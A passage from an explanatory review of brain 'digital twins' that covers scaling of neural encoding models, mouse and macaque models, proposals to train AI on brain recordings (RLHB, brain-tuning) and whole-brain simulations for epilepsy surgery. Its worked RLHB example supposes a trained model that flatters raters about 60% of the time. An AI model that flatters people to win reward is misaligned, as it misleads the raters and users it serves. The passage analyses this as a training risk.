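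Mineault and colleagues extended the curves to project how much recording it would take to explain 80% of the explainable variance. Macaque V1 would need about 3 hours and mouse V1 about 8, while macaque V4, which responds to more complex shapes, would need about 26. A session with Neuropixels, thin probes with hundreds of recording sites, lasts three to four hours at most, so a single session is barely long enough for macaque V1. V4 would need implanted electrodes that stay in place, or a method such as calcium imaging (filming cells that glow when active), which lets researchers combine recordings from several days.

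These are best-case figures. The test pictures generally resembled the training pictures, and all but one of the studies used still images of natural scenes, so we can learn little from the curves about how the same models would do on anything else. The studies also differed in their stimuli and data processing, and some reported correlations, which Mineault and colleagues squared to approximate FEVE.

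*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 but analyzed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. Accounting for 80% of the explainable variance therefore doesn't mean accounting for 80% of what the area does, and the same limit applies to the fMRI scores that left out noisy voxels.

### Why the core sets the limit

More recording helps only if the core can express what the neuron does. Mineault and colleagues illustrate this with a V1 neuron halfway between a simple cell and a complex cell. A simple cell responds to an edge only if the bright part is on the correct side, while a complex cell responds whichever side is bright. Suppose that the neuron gives the responses below, that the three pictures appear equally often, and that the core passes on only the brightness of each pixel.

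| Picture | Neuron's response | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, bright on the left | 10 | 8 |
| Edge, bright on the right | 6 | 4 |
| Plain gray | 2 | 6 |

Relative to gray, one edge is the exact negative of the other. A linear readout that raises its prediction for one edge must therefore lower it by the same amount for the other, but the neuron responds more to both edges than to gray. The readout can explain at most 25% of the variance. Showing the pictures a million times would make the predictions of 8, 4 and 6 very precise, but they would still be wrong. If the core had one more feature that responded to an edge whichever side was bright, the readout could match all three responses exactly.

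Their formula for this situation is

FEVE = R²core × σ(a log t + b log R²core + c)

where *R²core* is the share of the explainable variance that the core could account for with unlimited data, 0.25 in this example. As the recording time grows, the sigmoid approaches 1 and accuracy approaches *R²core*, but never exceeds it. The term with *b* reflects a second cost: the part of the response that the core misses acts as extra noise, so the readout also takes longer to learn.

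A core can itself improve with data. Mineault and colleagues assume that its quality follows a similar curve,

R²core = σ(a_core log(t × n) + c_core)

where *n* is the number of neurons, and *a_core* and *c_core* play the same roles as *a* and *c*. When they fitted the formulas to data from a mouse study, *a* came out at 1.13 and *a_core* at only 0.15. The difference is enormous. With natural logarithms, as in the regression formula, getting the readout's part of the curve from 50% to 80% takes about 3.4 times as much recording. Getting the core from 50% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much data. Nobody should trust a curve over that range, but it explains the strategy. A readout needs data from its own neuron, whereas any number of animals and sessions can contribute to a core.

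### The shared core in mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used this strategy in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They trained a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the core and fitted the rest of the model to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video from each. For comparison, they trained separate models from scratch on each new mouse.

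Mineault and colleagues, citing a preprint of this work, report that 16 minutes of data from a new mouse gave the same performance with the shared core as 76 minutes without it. In the published version, the reduction in data depends on the test. On natural videos, models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 (a correlation divided by the highest one possible given the noise) with less than 30 minutes of data, while the separate models needed more than 60. On drifting striped patches, the shared-core models passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of data, while the separate models needed more than an hour.

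The striped patches are more interesting because no part of the model had trained on them. The shared core also helped with still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots and noise patterns, so it had learned something more general than how mice respond to one kind of film. Wang and colleagues also measured each neuron's preferred edge orientation in both the animal and the model. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two measurements typically differed by only 4 degrees. In a separate mouse whose brain tissue had been mapped under an electron microscope, predictions of a neuron's anatomical cell type from its readout weights were correct 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance among the 11 types. The model was not trained on anatomical data, so its readouts must reflect real properties of the cells.

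The scores are less impressive, since a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the explainable variance, roughly half the 80% in the roadmap's projections. The mice were also awake but held in place, watching a screen without performing a task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have modeled only parts of the mouse visual system during passive viewing. Meta's researchers make much the same criticism of TRIBE v2.

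A larger project, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), has since tested how far more data can take this approach, using recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Making the models bigger stopped helping at around 80 million parameters, but adding data kept improving the predictions. A small version of the model predicted the next second of activity from the video and the preceding activity. Increasing its training data from 8 recording sessions to 323 raised the correlation with the recorded activity from 0.25 to 0.32. These are single-trial correlations that aren't corrected for noise, so they would look worse than Wang and colleagues' scores even if the models were equally good.

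Willeke and colleagues call the gains beyond the first eight mice modest, as the roadmap's formula would predict. With a slope of 0.15, 40 times as much data raises a core from 50% to only about 64%. Willeke and colleagues hope that richer data will eventually produce a sudden jump in ability, as they believe happened with language models, but their results don't show one. Andreas Tolias of Stanford co-wrote the roadmap and both mouse papers, so much of the evidence for starting with animals comes from people who had already chosen that approach.

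### Macaque models

Macaque vision is much closer to human vision, but there are far fewer recordings of macaque neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) fitted digital twins to neurons in two macaque visual areas and kept the neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). The lower share in V4 fits the roadmap's expectation that later areas are harder to model. The threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.4 means that the model explains 16% of the variance in the averaged response.

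Most large macaque datasets cover the pathway that recognizes objects. For the pathway that handles motion and spatial relations, the largest earlier dataset of responses to natural stimuli covered only 45 neurons. *STSBench* (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of 2,244 neurons from two macaques that watched about 4,500 video clips, each lasting a fifth of a second. Some of these "neurons" are small groups of cells that the recording could not separate.

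Other groups use the term "digital twin" for models of data closer to fMRI. The V4 twin in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) was trained on images of the brain's surface in three macaques. Its units are squares 90 micrometers wide, which are far smaller than an fMRI voxel but are not single neurons.

Working with animals may also help answer the complaint that large models predict without explaining. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports that a much smaller and simpler model of macaque visual cortex, built by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, is far better than the leading large models at showing how the brain makes sense of what it sees. If a core is small enough to analyze, researchers can work out what it computes and then test their findings on the animal.

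### From macaques to people

The step from macaques to people is the weakest part of the plan. Mineault and colleagues describe fine-tuning a macaque core on human data as a possible route but do not test it. They acknowledge that human and macaque brains differ in how they represent and organize vision. The algebra above works only if the human neurons in a voxel are readouts of the same core. If they are not, the core limits accuracy for people just as the pixel core did for the V1 neuron, and more human scans would not help unless they were also used to change the core.

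*Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* showed five macaques 700 photographs that people had also viewed for the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of human fMRI responses. Using the same images for both species avoids a problem with many cross-species comparisons, where the images differ. But the macaque data come from only 181 recording sites, and 170 of those were in regions that respond mainly to faces, so a core trained on them would be a strange starting point for a general model of human vision.

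*Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared AI models with brain data from humans and macaques by checking whether pictures that evoke similar responses in the model also do so in the brain. The results for the two species agreed in early visual areas, but in higher areas the models ranked differently for each species. If that is right, a macaque core would transfer well to the early areas, which are already the easiest to model in humans, and poorly to the higher areas, where a twin would be most useful. However, the human data came from three people looking at photographs of objects, while the macaque data came from other object images and, for the early areas, textures, so the disagreement could be due to the different pictures as much as to differences between the brains.

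A model that accurately predicts responses in an animal's brain may still work differently from that brain. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) found that language models predict visual responses accurately in monkeys as well as in humans. Monkeys do not have language, so the models' accuracy must come from something else, such as information about which objects tend to appear together.

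Language is a bigger obstacle, because no animal has a counterpart to it. A core trained on macaques could help to model how a person sees a speaker's face, but not how they understand what the speaker is saying. Mineault and colleagues make a partial exception to their plan for auditory cortex, since hearing is greatly expanded in humans and specialized for language. They think there may soon be enough human recordings to build a twin of this area directly, perhaps after some pretraining on macaques, because researchers are already putting electrodes in patients' brains to develop implants that restore speech. But auditory cortex is only where the processing of speech begins, so even this twin would leave out most of what it takes to understand a sentence.

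Models of language, then, must rely mostly on human data, and there is some evidence that they can. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, written by researchers who propose the method, reports that language models fine-tuned on human brain recordings can predict brain activity for new people and new stories. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, found that fine-tuning a model's representations of spoken language on fMRI improved predictions of electrical recordings from inside the skull. Each electrode sums the activity of many neurons, so the result does not show that fMRI can improve models of single cells. But it does show slow, blurry human data improving a model of faster and finer recordings, the reverse of the order the roadmap recommends.

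## The case that human recordings can teach AI human judgment

Animal recordings can show how a brain turns light into the perception of a face, but they contain little about how a person decides whether a joke is cruel or an excuse is honest. Some researchers want human recordings for that reason. They care less about building a digital twin than about using brain activity to train other AI systems, and an encoding model is at most a tool for that training.

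*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) presents the broadest version of the idea. It is a theoretical paper with no experiment of its own, by Maël Donoso of Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne. It starts from the fact that all the text, code and ratings used to train AI are products of human brains. Here B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is their observable actions, and B*(t) is the part of B(t) that a scanner captures. Every voluntary action in A(t) originates in B(t), but much of B(t), such as the doubts behind a confident answer or the word a writer almost chose, never becomes an action. Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t), despite its noise, includes some of what A(t) leaves out.

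### What ratings miss

AI companies currently teach models human preferences mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. A rating doesn't show how the rater reached it, or whether they were certain or guessing.

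Mineault and colleagues list the situations in which they think brain data could help most:

- People find it hard to give an explicit label, as with moral judgments, complex emotions and long-term decisions.
- People can do something but can't explain how, such as avoiding a car accident or sensing that a conversation has gone wrong.
- The aim is to teach the process of reaching a decision, as in planning.
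- The hidden state itself matters, especially if it conflicts with behavior, as when someone flatters or deceives.

Donoso sorts the brain activity that might be useful into four levels and pairs each with a weakness of current AI models.

| Level | Some of the regions involved | What recordings might reveal | Weakness in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visual, auditory and touch areas | How people represent what they sense | Fragile perception |
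| Valuation | Ventral striatum, ventromedial prefrontal cortex, orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala, insula | Reward, worth, confidence | Imperfect alignment with human values |
| Execution | Dorsolateral prefrontal, anterior cingulate and frontopolar cortex | Following a rule, doubting it, switching to another | Limited reasoning and planning |
| Integration | Inferior frontal gyrus, angular gyrus, temporo-parietal junction | Language, concepts, other people's intentions | Shallow concepts |

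AI reasoning has improved enormously without any brain data, so valuation now carries most of the argument.

Neuroscientists know a fair amount about the valuation regions. The ventral striatum, deep below the cortex, responds to the prospect of a reward, even when the cue appears too briefly for the person to notice. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, tracks how much a person values things as different as food and money. It seems to put them on one scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. Its activity also reflects confidence and changes when the person exercises self-control. The neighboring orbitofrontal cortex tracks the size of a reward and how much someone would pay for it. The amygdala responds to emotionally important things, and the insula responds to the state of the body. Donoso suggests recording all five at once with fMRI, which reaches deep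 regions that scalp electrodes cannot.

### Adding a brain signal to training

Donoso's main proposal is reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). Raters would do their usual work in a scanner, or wearing an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Software would reduce the activity of their valuation regions to one number per answer. The AI model would then train to maximize

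J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *r* is the predicted rating. The last term is standard in RLHF: π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is an earlier version of it, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that version. The new part is *B*, the brain signal, with a weight of α. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

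π_ref(y|x) × exp( [r(x, y) + αB(x, y)] / β )

Suppose a model has two answers, which its earlier version gave equally often. Raters score the flattering answer 0.8 and the honest one 0.6, but the raters' brain signals are 0.1 for the flattering answer and 0.5 for the honest one. With β at 0.5 and no brain signal, the trained model flatters about 60% of the time. Adding the brain signal with α at 1 lowers that to about 40%.

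I chose those numbers to favor honesty, and a real brain might not.

Praise is rewarding, so the ventral striatum may respond more to flattery than to an unwelcome truth. The extra term would then make the problem worse.

During training, the model produces a huge number of answers that nobody has read in a scanner. RLHB therefore needs a second predictor to estimate the brain signal for each new answer, just as the reward model estimates its rating. Donoso mentions TRIBE v2 as a possible starting point but acknowledges that such models' training data may not cover the relevant signals. TRIBE v2 predicts activity in the accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, but its scores below the cortex are low, and it was trained on recordings of people watching films and listening to stories rather than judging answers.

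Donoso's other proposal, chain of thought from human brain, applies the same idea to reasoning. People would work through a problem in the scanner, and activity in their execution regions would indicate when a step seemed unreliable. For a problem *x*, the steps so far *h* and a possible next step *z*, the model would maximize

J(θ) = E[ r(x, h, z) − β log( π_θ(z|x, h) / π_ref(z|x, h) ) − γB(x, h, z) ]

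*B* now counts against a step, weighted by γ. If every possible next step had a large penalty, the model could go back and try another route. One difficulty, Donoso points out, is that hard problems can take people hours or days, while scanning sessions are short.

### Supervising the steps with neural data

Process supervision means training a model on how to reach an answer as well as on the answer itself. Companies usually do it with written reasoning steps. Mineault and colleagues describe three ways to do it with brain data instead.

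The simplest way to teach a model human judgment from brain recordings is to adjust a vision or language model until its internal activations resemble the brain activity of people who receive the same input. A more ambitious method would train a language model to predict the neural activity of a person solving the same problem, generate those predictions as hidden "brain tokens", and use them to write its answer. A third method applies to programs that search through possible moves, as in the board game Go. Brain recordings of players would show which moves they were considering, and the program would learn to divide its search time among moves in similar proportions.

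Mineault and colleagues recommend at least ten hours of recording per person, preferably during games that involve cooperation and reading other people's intentions, such as Diplomacy or poker. They also say researchers should first find a task where brain data beats behavioral data, either because it provides information that behavior can't or because it provides more information per dollar.

The second condition is hard to meet. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, and many other kinds of behavior carry at most 10. The best fMRI decoders in their survey extracted 6.95 bits per second for text and 3.24 for images, while one speech decoder using electrodes in the brain reached 13.33. Since fMRI is also expensive, they see it as suitable for a proof of concept and look to implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound for larger datasets. These figures measure how quickly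 a decoder can recover words or pictures, not how much a recording reveals about someone's judgment.

### Inferring what the brain is trying to achieve

Researchers could try to infer the goals behind brain activity instead of copying the activity itself. An AI system learns by reducing a loss function, a measure of its error, or by increasing a reward. Mineault and colleagues ask whether scientists could find the brain's equivalents, keep the desirable ones, such as concern for others, and leave out drives toward aggression or power.

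One method is to train several networks on different goals and see which network's activations best predict brain recordings. So far this has not identified the right goal. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of English speakers equally well. Mineault and colleagues also found that vision scores on Brain-Score, Schrimpf's platform, had barely risen in six years, which fits poorly with Schrimpf's account of steady progress toward the noise ceiling.

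For rewards, there is a more direct route. Dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, the difference between what an animal expected and what it got. In the standard theory,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where δ is the prediction error, *r* is the reward, *V* is the expected future reward in a given situation, and γ (unrelated to the weight above) discounts rewards that come later. Anyone who knew δ and *V* could solve for *r*. If a person expected 5, nothing further is to come, and the error is +2, the reward was worth 7. But an error of +2 is equally consistent with an expectation of 1 and a reward of 3, so the method needs a separate measure of what the person expected.

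Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers rewards from choices. It has a similar problem, because many rewards can explain the same choices, and it has to assume how rational the person is. Mineault and colleagues think that combining choices with prediction errors from the brain could narrow the possibilities, but few researchers have tried this. Human rewards also change over time. Water is worth less after a drink, and what people want changes over their lives.

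Songbirds provide the best example of a learned standard becoming an internal reward. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire more when its own attempt goes better than expected. This counts against the view that animal recordings can reveal little about values, because the mechanism may be easier to find in animals even if the content of human values is not. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose work the roadmap discusses, would look for the roots of human social and moral motives in innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but TRIBE v2 does not predict activity in either region.

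### Brain-tuning

Researchers have already used human brain data to improve AI models that recognize objects, and more recently models of speech and language. In brain-tuning, the method used for speech and language, the scans change the feature extractor as well as the readout. If *f_θ* is a speech model with weights θ, *x_t* is the sound leading up to scan *t*, and *y_t* is the recorded activity, brain-tuning looks for the θ and the readout *W* that minimize

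Σ ‖y_t − W f_θ(x_t)‖²

After brain-tuning, researchers can discard *W* and use the altered speech model for other tasks. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) brain-tuned three speech models separately for each listener, using 24 stories for training.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned a single speech model on brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They then fitted new readouts for people whose recordings had not been used in tuning. The tuned model needed about a fifth as much data from each new person to match the original model's best score. With all the data, scores rose by up to 50%, though they fell slightly in auditory cortex. Predictions for language regions also improved in 16 people from another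 dataset who heard a different story.

Moussa and Toneva's later model, described in *RABBiT* (2026), needs no new readout. After training on the brain responses of six people watching *Friends*, it predicted the average responses of 324 new people to spoken stories. It is about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2, but predicted responses better in auditory and temporal language regions. The two models were roughly tied in frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 did better in the precuneus and posterior cingulate. Without brain-tuning, the smaller model's score dropped to about 60% of the full version's. Five minutes of scans from a new listener improved its predictions for that person.

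The benefit shrinks when the type of recording changes as well. Vaidya and colleagues tested fMRI-tuned speech models on recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine patients who listened to a podcast. Tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by 1.16% for fluctuations slower than 0.25 cycles per second and by 0.602% for faster ones. The improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of training stories, so each further gain of the same size takes much more scanning than the last.

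An AI model that predicts brains better is not necessarily more capable. In the 2025 study, brain-tuning improved the speech model on two tasks, identifying speech sounds and classifying sentences from their phonetics. But tuning the model on the internal features of Llama 2, a language model, worked just as well, so the researchers could have achieved the same gains on these tasks without brain scans and at far lower cost.

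Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, ran a broader test with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama on more than 200 language datasets. They trained some models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. Overall, these models did worse than control models trained the same way on scans in shuffled order, though the GPT-2 results were weaker. This is decent evidence that information that helps predict brain activity also helps with language.

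Models tuned to better predict brain activity beat the controls in every setting. This comparison is less convincing because the controls had gone through adversarial training, which pushes a model to remove information, and the brain-tuned models had not. Compared with the original models, the brain-tuned models did better in most settings but worse in some.

All these tasks test language rather than judgment. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) come closer to judgment in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* by tuning an audio-video model on brain recordings of people watching *Friends*, targeting the superior temporal sulcus, a region important for understanding other people. But understanding why a character is upset is different from judging who is in the right.

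### The four premises

The argument for teaching AI human values from brain recordings needs four things to be true:

1. Valuation regions encode how much something is worth to a person.
2. fMRI measures this activity well enough to use.
3. An AI model can learn the code and apply it to new cases.
4. The code adds something that choices and ratings do not.

It is established that valuation regions encode the worth of rewards such as food and money. But "value" in this research means roughly how much someone wants a thing, whereas aligning AI with human values also requires knowing what people think is right. Someone can badly want a cigarette and wish they didn't. The same regions also respond to novelty, effort and emotional importance, so activity in them does not prove that a person values what they see. If a region responded to 80% of the answers a rater likes and 40% of those that are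 merely surprising, and the two kinds were equally common, only 67% of its responses would be to answers the rater likes. Recording other regions could help separate these explanations, as Donoso suggests, but researchers would have to show that this works for AI answers.

When averaged over many trials, fMRI measures worth well enough that neuroscientists could use it to find these regions. RLHB needs a usable signal for each answer, and it remains conjecture that fMRI can provide one. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio for a single reading is 0.3, somewhat below the range for photographs in visual cortex. By the noise-ceiling formula, even a perfect model could explain only 8% of the variance in one reading, and reaching 80% would require averaging about 44 readings. No rater could react naturally to the same answer 44 times. A company could scan 44 raters instead, but averaging their readings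 would erase the individual differences that make values hard to agree on.

Brain-tuning shows that models can learn from recordings of brain responses to language and apply what they learn to new people and stories. There are only hints that models can learn values this way. Researchers have used EEG signals of reward and error to train robots, and Donoso cites a 2026 study that used EEG to align AI image generation with people's preferences. But in one attempt, fine-tuning language models on fMRI from moral decisions had no benefit, and a signal derived from TRIBE's predictions failed to predict which parts of YouTube videos people replay.

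A model can also learn the wrong thing and still predict well. Mariya Toneva, who co-wrote most of the brain-tuning papers, describes an example in The Transmitter. Language models trained only on text predicted activity in auditory cortex, apparently because longer written words tend to have more sounds. When her team removed the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict that activity. The team caught the mistake because neuroscientists understand auditory cortex well. Nobody understands how the brain evaluates moral arguments nearly as well, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to spot.

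The claim that brain signals add information beyond choices and ratings is the most important of the four, and it is conjecture. In the RLHB formula, if the brain signal were just a rescaled rating, so that *B* = *cr* + *d* with *c* positive, the result would be identical to ordinary RLHF with β reduced to β / (1 + αc). A company could get the same effect by lowering β, without recording anyone's brain. RLHB can therefore improve on RLHF only through the part of the brain signal that ratings cannot predict, and that part also contains scanner noise and the effects of the rater's hunger and unrelated thoughts.

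Besides collecting ratings, researchers can ask people how confident they are, track their eyes, or have them judge which of several pictures are most alike, all without a brain scanner. Mineault and colleagues describe vision models that became more robust after training on such similarity judgments. A fair test of RLHB would be to scan people while they rate AI answers, then compare a reward model trained on the ratings and scans with one trained on ratings alone. Researchers could judge each model by how well it predicts what the same people endorse after time to reflect. For the ratings-only model, the money saved on scanning should go toward more ratings and better questions.

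## The case that a twin must simulate the brain's workings

TRIBE v2, the mouse models and the brain-tuned speech models all learn to predict the brain's response to a stimulus. Some computational neuroscientists think that no such model is a digital twin, however good its predictions. A brain is active even before a stimulus arrives, so they think a twin needs an internal state that changes over time by itself. They also think researchers should be able to disturb that state to see what happens, and correct it with new measurements from the living brain.

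The term "digital twin" came from industry, and the medical version keeps the idea of modeling one particular individual. *Virtual brain twins* (Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues, 2024) defines a twin as a "personalized, generative and adaptive" model of a person's brain, meaning that it is built from that person's data, produces brain activity by itself, and can change as new recordings come in. This definition requires only enough biological detail to explain the features of the data that matter for the question at hand. *Virtual brain models* (D'Angelo, Gandini Wheeler-Kingshott and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a copy of the brain's structure. Clinical reviews tend to agree that prediction is not enough. *From fragmented neurotechnologies to closed-loop brain health systems* describes a digital twin as "not merely a large database or a predictive algorithm".

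*From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (Muzy, 2026) gives the strictest definition, which requires a twin to keep a running state and continuously align it with measurements from the brain. TRIBE v2 doesn't meet it, but neither do most brain simulations, because researchers usually fit them to old recordings and restart them for every run.

### One equation per region

The main alternative to an encoding model is a whole-brain simulation. Simulating every neuron is rarely practical. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, cite a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, that needs about 200 core-hours of computing to produce 10 seconds of activity. Most modelers therefore track only the average activity of each brain region. In slightly simplified form, the equation in *Cohort-amortized personalization* (2026)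 is

dxᵢ/dt = L(xᵢ) + G Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ S(xⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ)) + noise

Here *xᵢ* is the activity of region *i*, and *L* describes how the region would behave alone. The sum adds up the input from every other region *j*. *Cᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, τᵢⱼ is the time a signal takes to travel along it, and *S* converts activity into the signal that a region sends. *G* scales all the connections together. A second equation converts the simulated activity into what a scanner or electrode would record, which for fMRI means adding the slow blood response.

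Modelers fit the equation to a person in three steps. An ordinary MRI scan shows the shape and position of the regions. Diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibers, provides the connection strengths. Finally, the modelers adjust the remaining settings to make the simulated recordings resemble the person's real ones.

Two identical regions, with no delay or noise, are enough to show how such a model works:

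dx₁/dt = −ax₁ + gx₂
dx₂/dt = −ax₂ + gx₁

Each region's activity dies away at rate *a*, while input from the other region pushes it up with strength *g*. If both are equally active, their activity grows at rate *g* − *a*. With *a* at 1 and *g* at 0.8, a burst of activity fades at rate 0.2, five times more slowly than in an isolated region, so the pair retains a trace of past input for longer. With *g* at 1.2, the activity grows, which is a crude model of a seizure. Cutting the connection sets *g* to 0, and activity in both regions fades.

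Modelers represent drugs and diseases in a similar way, by changing the equation's parameters. In multiple sclerosis, damaged fibers conduct more slowly, so modelers lengthen the delays τᵢⱼ. For Parkinson's disease, they change the weights of particular connections. Bossard and colleagues discuss a model of 68 regions in which researchers change how long synapses stay active and how strongly neurons slow down after firing. These changes shift the model between activity that resembles wakefulness and the slow waves of anesthesia or deep sleep.

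### Planning epilepsy surgery

Epilepsy surgery is the most developed use of these models. When drugs fail, surgeons may remove the regions where a patient's seizures start, but finding those regions is difficult. Around 40% of patients still have seizures after surgery, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, and the success rate has barely improved in 50 years.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient divides the brain into 162 regions and gives each one an excitability setting. Wang, Woodman and colleagues explain in *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)* that an isolated region in the model is quiet when this setting is below −2.062 and produces seizure-like oscillations between −2.062 and −1.025. The connections between regions in the patient's brain shift these thresholds, so a region's excitability alone does not determine whether it will start a seizure. The software fits the settings to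 seizures recorded by electrodes in the patient's brain and flags the regions most likely to be the source.

*Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling* (Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on the records of 53 patients. On average, clinicians had also identified 64% of the regions the model flagged, but the model flagged only 44% of the regions the clinicians had identified.

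The disagreements are hard to interpret because the clinicians can be wrong too. The model flagged 84 regions that the clinicians had not, and 25 of these had no electrode, so the clinicians had no direct recordings from them. Among the 28 patients who had surgery, those who still had seizures afterward had more of these model-only regions left in their brains than those who became seizure-free. This could mean the model found seizure sources that the surgeons missed. But the patients who still had seizures also had more model-only regions to begin with, perhaps because their epilepsy was more widespread and harder to treat.

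Wang, Woodman and colleagues also tried "virtual surgery", in which they removed regions from a fitted model and ran it again. For one patient, the model identified three regions as the source of the seizures, and the clinicians identified two of them. The surgeons removed those two regions, along with three others to reach them. When the researchers removed the same five regions from the model, its seizures became weaker but did not stop, as happened with the patient.

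In a second patient, surgeons had removed 19 regions and the seizures had stopped. The seizures also stopped in the simulation, which is not surprising after such a large operation. The simulation also suggested that removing four to six well-chosen regions would have been enough, depending on the overall strength of the connections, but nobody can check this in the patient because all 19 regions are gone.

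A randomized trial, EPINOV, should provide much better evidence. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP* lists 356 participants in two groups. Surgical teams use the model's output for only one group. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to finish by late 2026, with the analysis to follow. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, describe personalized models of this kind as "largely investigational". They warn that locating the source of seizures more accurately does not automatically make more patients seizure-free.

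### What an encoding model leaves out

TRIBE v2 could not be used for virtual surgery, even in principle. It predicts each point on the cortex with a separate readout from features that depend only on the stimulus, so deleting the visual cortex from the output would not change the predictions for any other region. In a simulation, every region connected to the visual cortex would lose an input.

The same design explains most of the model's other gaps:

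- **Spontaneous activity:** given a dark, silent film, TRIBE v2 makes the same prediction every time, whereas a resting brain keeps changing.
- **Memory:** it can use what was on screen within its 100-second window, but it has no record of an earlier scene or of what the viewer has been worrying about since breakfast.
- **Goals and instructions:** if one person follows the plot and another counts the red cars, the input is the same, and so is the prediction for a typical viewer. Adding the instruction to the transcript would not help, because the model would process it as more speech that the viewer hears.
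- **Learning:** its weights are fixed after training, so it predicts the same response to the tenth viewing of a clip as to the first.
- **Drugs:** it has no setting that corresponds to a receptor or a synapse.

The remaining gap is action, since d'Ascoli and colleagues concede that their model treats the brain as a passive observer. People look around, ask questions and walk out of rooms, so what they see and hear next depends on what they do. A volunteer watching television in a scanner has almost no influence over what comes next. A model trained on such recordings therefore lacks an output for actions and also cannot learn how actions affect what a person sees and hears.

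D'Ascoli and colleagues nonetheless present TRIBE v2 as a platform for interpreting neural function "through intervention". Researchers can change the film or sentence and see how the predicted response changes, but they cannot use the model to find out what would happen if they intervened on the brain.

### What the simulations leave out

Whole-brain simulations fill only some of these gaps. They have spontaneous activity, a state that carries over from one moment to the next, and settings for drugs and lesions. Most do not pursue goals or perform tasks, and the 68-region model does not learn because its synapses are fixed.

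These models are also not built to predict the response to an arbitrary film or speech. A modeler can send a pulse of input to the simulated visual cortex, but a model that describes each region by its average activity can't distinguish a face from a house if both raise the average equally. The "digital twin brain" covered in *Human brain computing and brain-inspired intelligence* is a partial exception. It simulates up to 20 billion spiking neurons, and its developers have compared it with real brains at rest and during tasks. The resemblance improved as the simulation got closer to the brain in scale and architecture.

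D'Angelo and colleagues, who favor whole-brain models, acknowledge that these models have defects. Diffusion MRI cannot show which way signals travel along a fiber, or whether they excite or inhibit the region at the other end. The standard models therefore treat every connection as two-way and excitatory, which is wrong for parts of the brain such as the cerebellum. They also use the same type of equation for every region, even though the regions' circuits differ greatly.

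A more basic problem is that different settings can produce the same recordings. In the two-region example, the shared activity grows at a rate of 0.2 when *a* is 1 and *g* is 1.2, but also when *a* is −0.1 and *g* is 0.1, which makes each region slightly unstable alone. If the regions always rise and fall together, recordings cannot distinguish the two models. But cutting the connection stops the runaway activity in the first model and not in the second, so the models imply opposite decisions about surgery. Stimulating just one region would help to tell them apart, because the difference in activity between the regions fades at a rate of 2.2 in the first model and does not fade in the second. Perturbing a model is therefore of limited use unless someone has also perturbed the brain.

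Bossard and colleagues conclude that the two approaches suit different questions. They describe models like TRIBE v2 as "predictive complements and empirical benchmarks", not replacements for simulations. An encoding model shows how much of a recording can be predicted from the stimulus, which sets a target for simulations. A simulation can connect a change in a receptor to a change in brain activity, but its predictions may be inaccurate and other settings may also fit the data. Destexhe helped develop the simulations under review, so the favorable conclusion about their role is unsurprising, but Bossard and colleagues do not claim that simulations predict better than encoding models.

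Researchers can also combine the two. One method discussed in the review splits the equation into

dX/dt = f_known(X) + f_learned(X)

The first part contains the established equations, and the second is a trainable function, such as a neural network, that learns what they get wrong. But the learned part may absorb several unrelated errors at once, which makes it hard to interpret.

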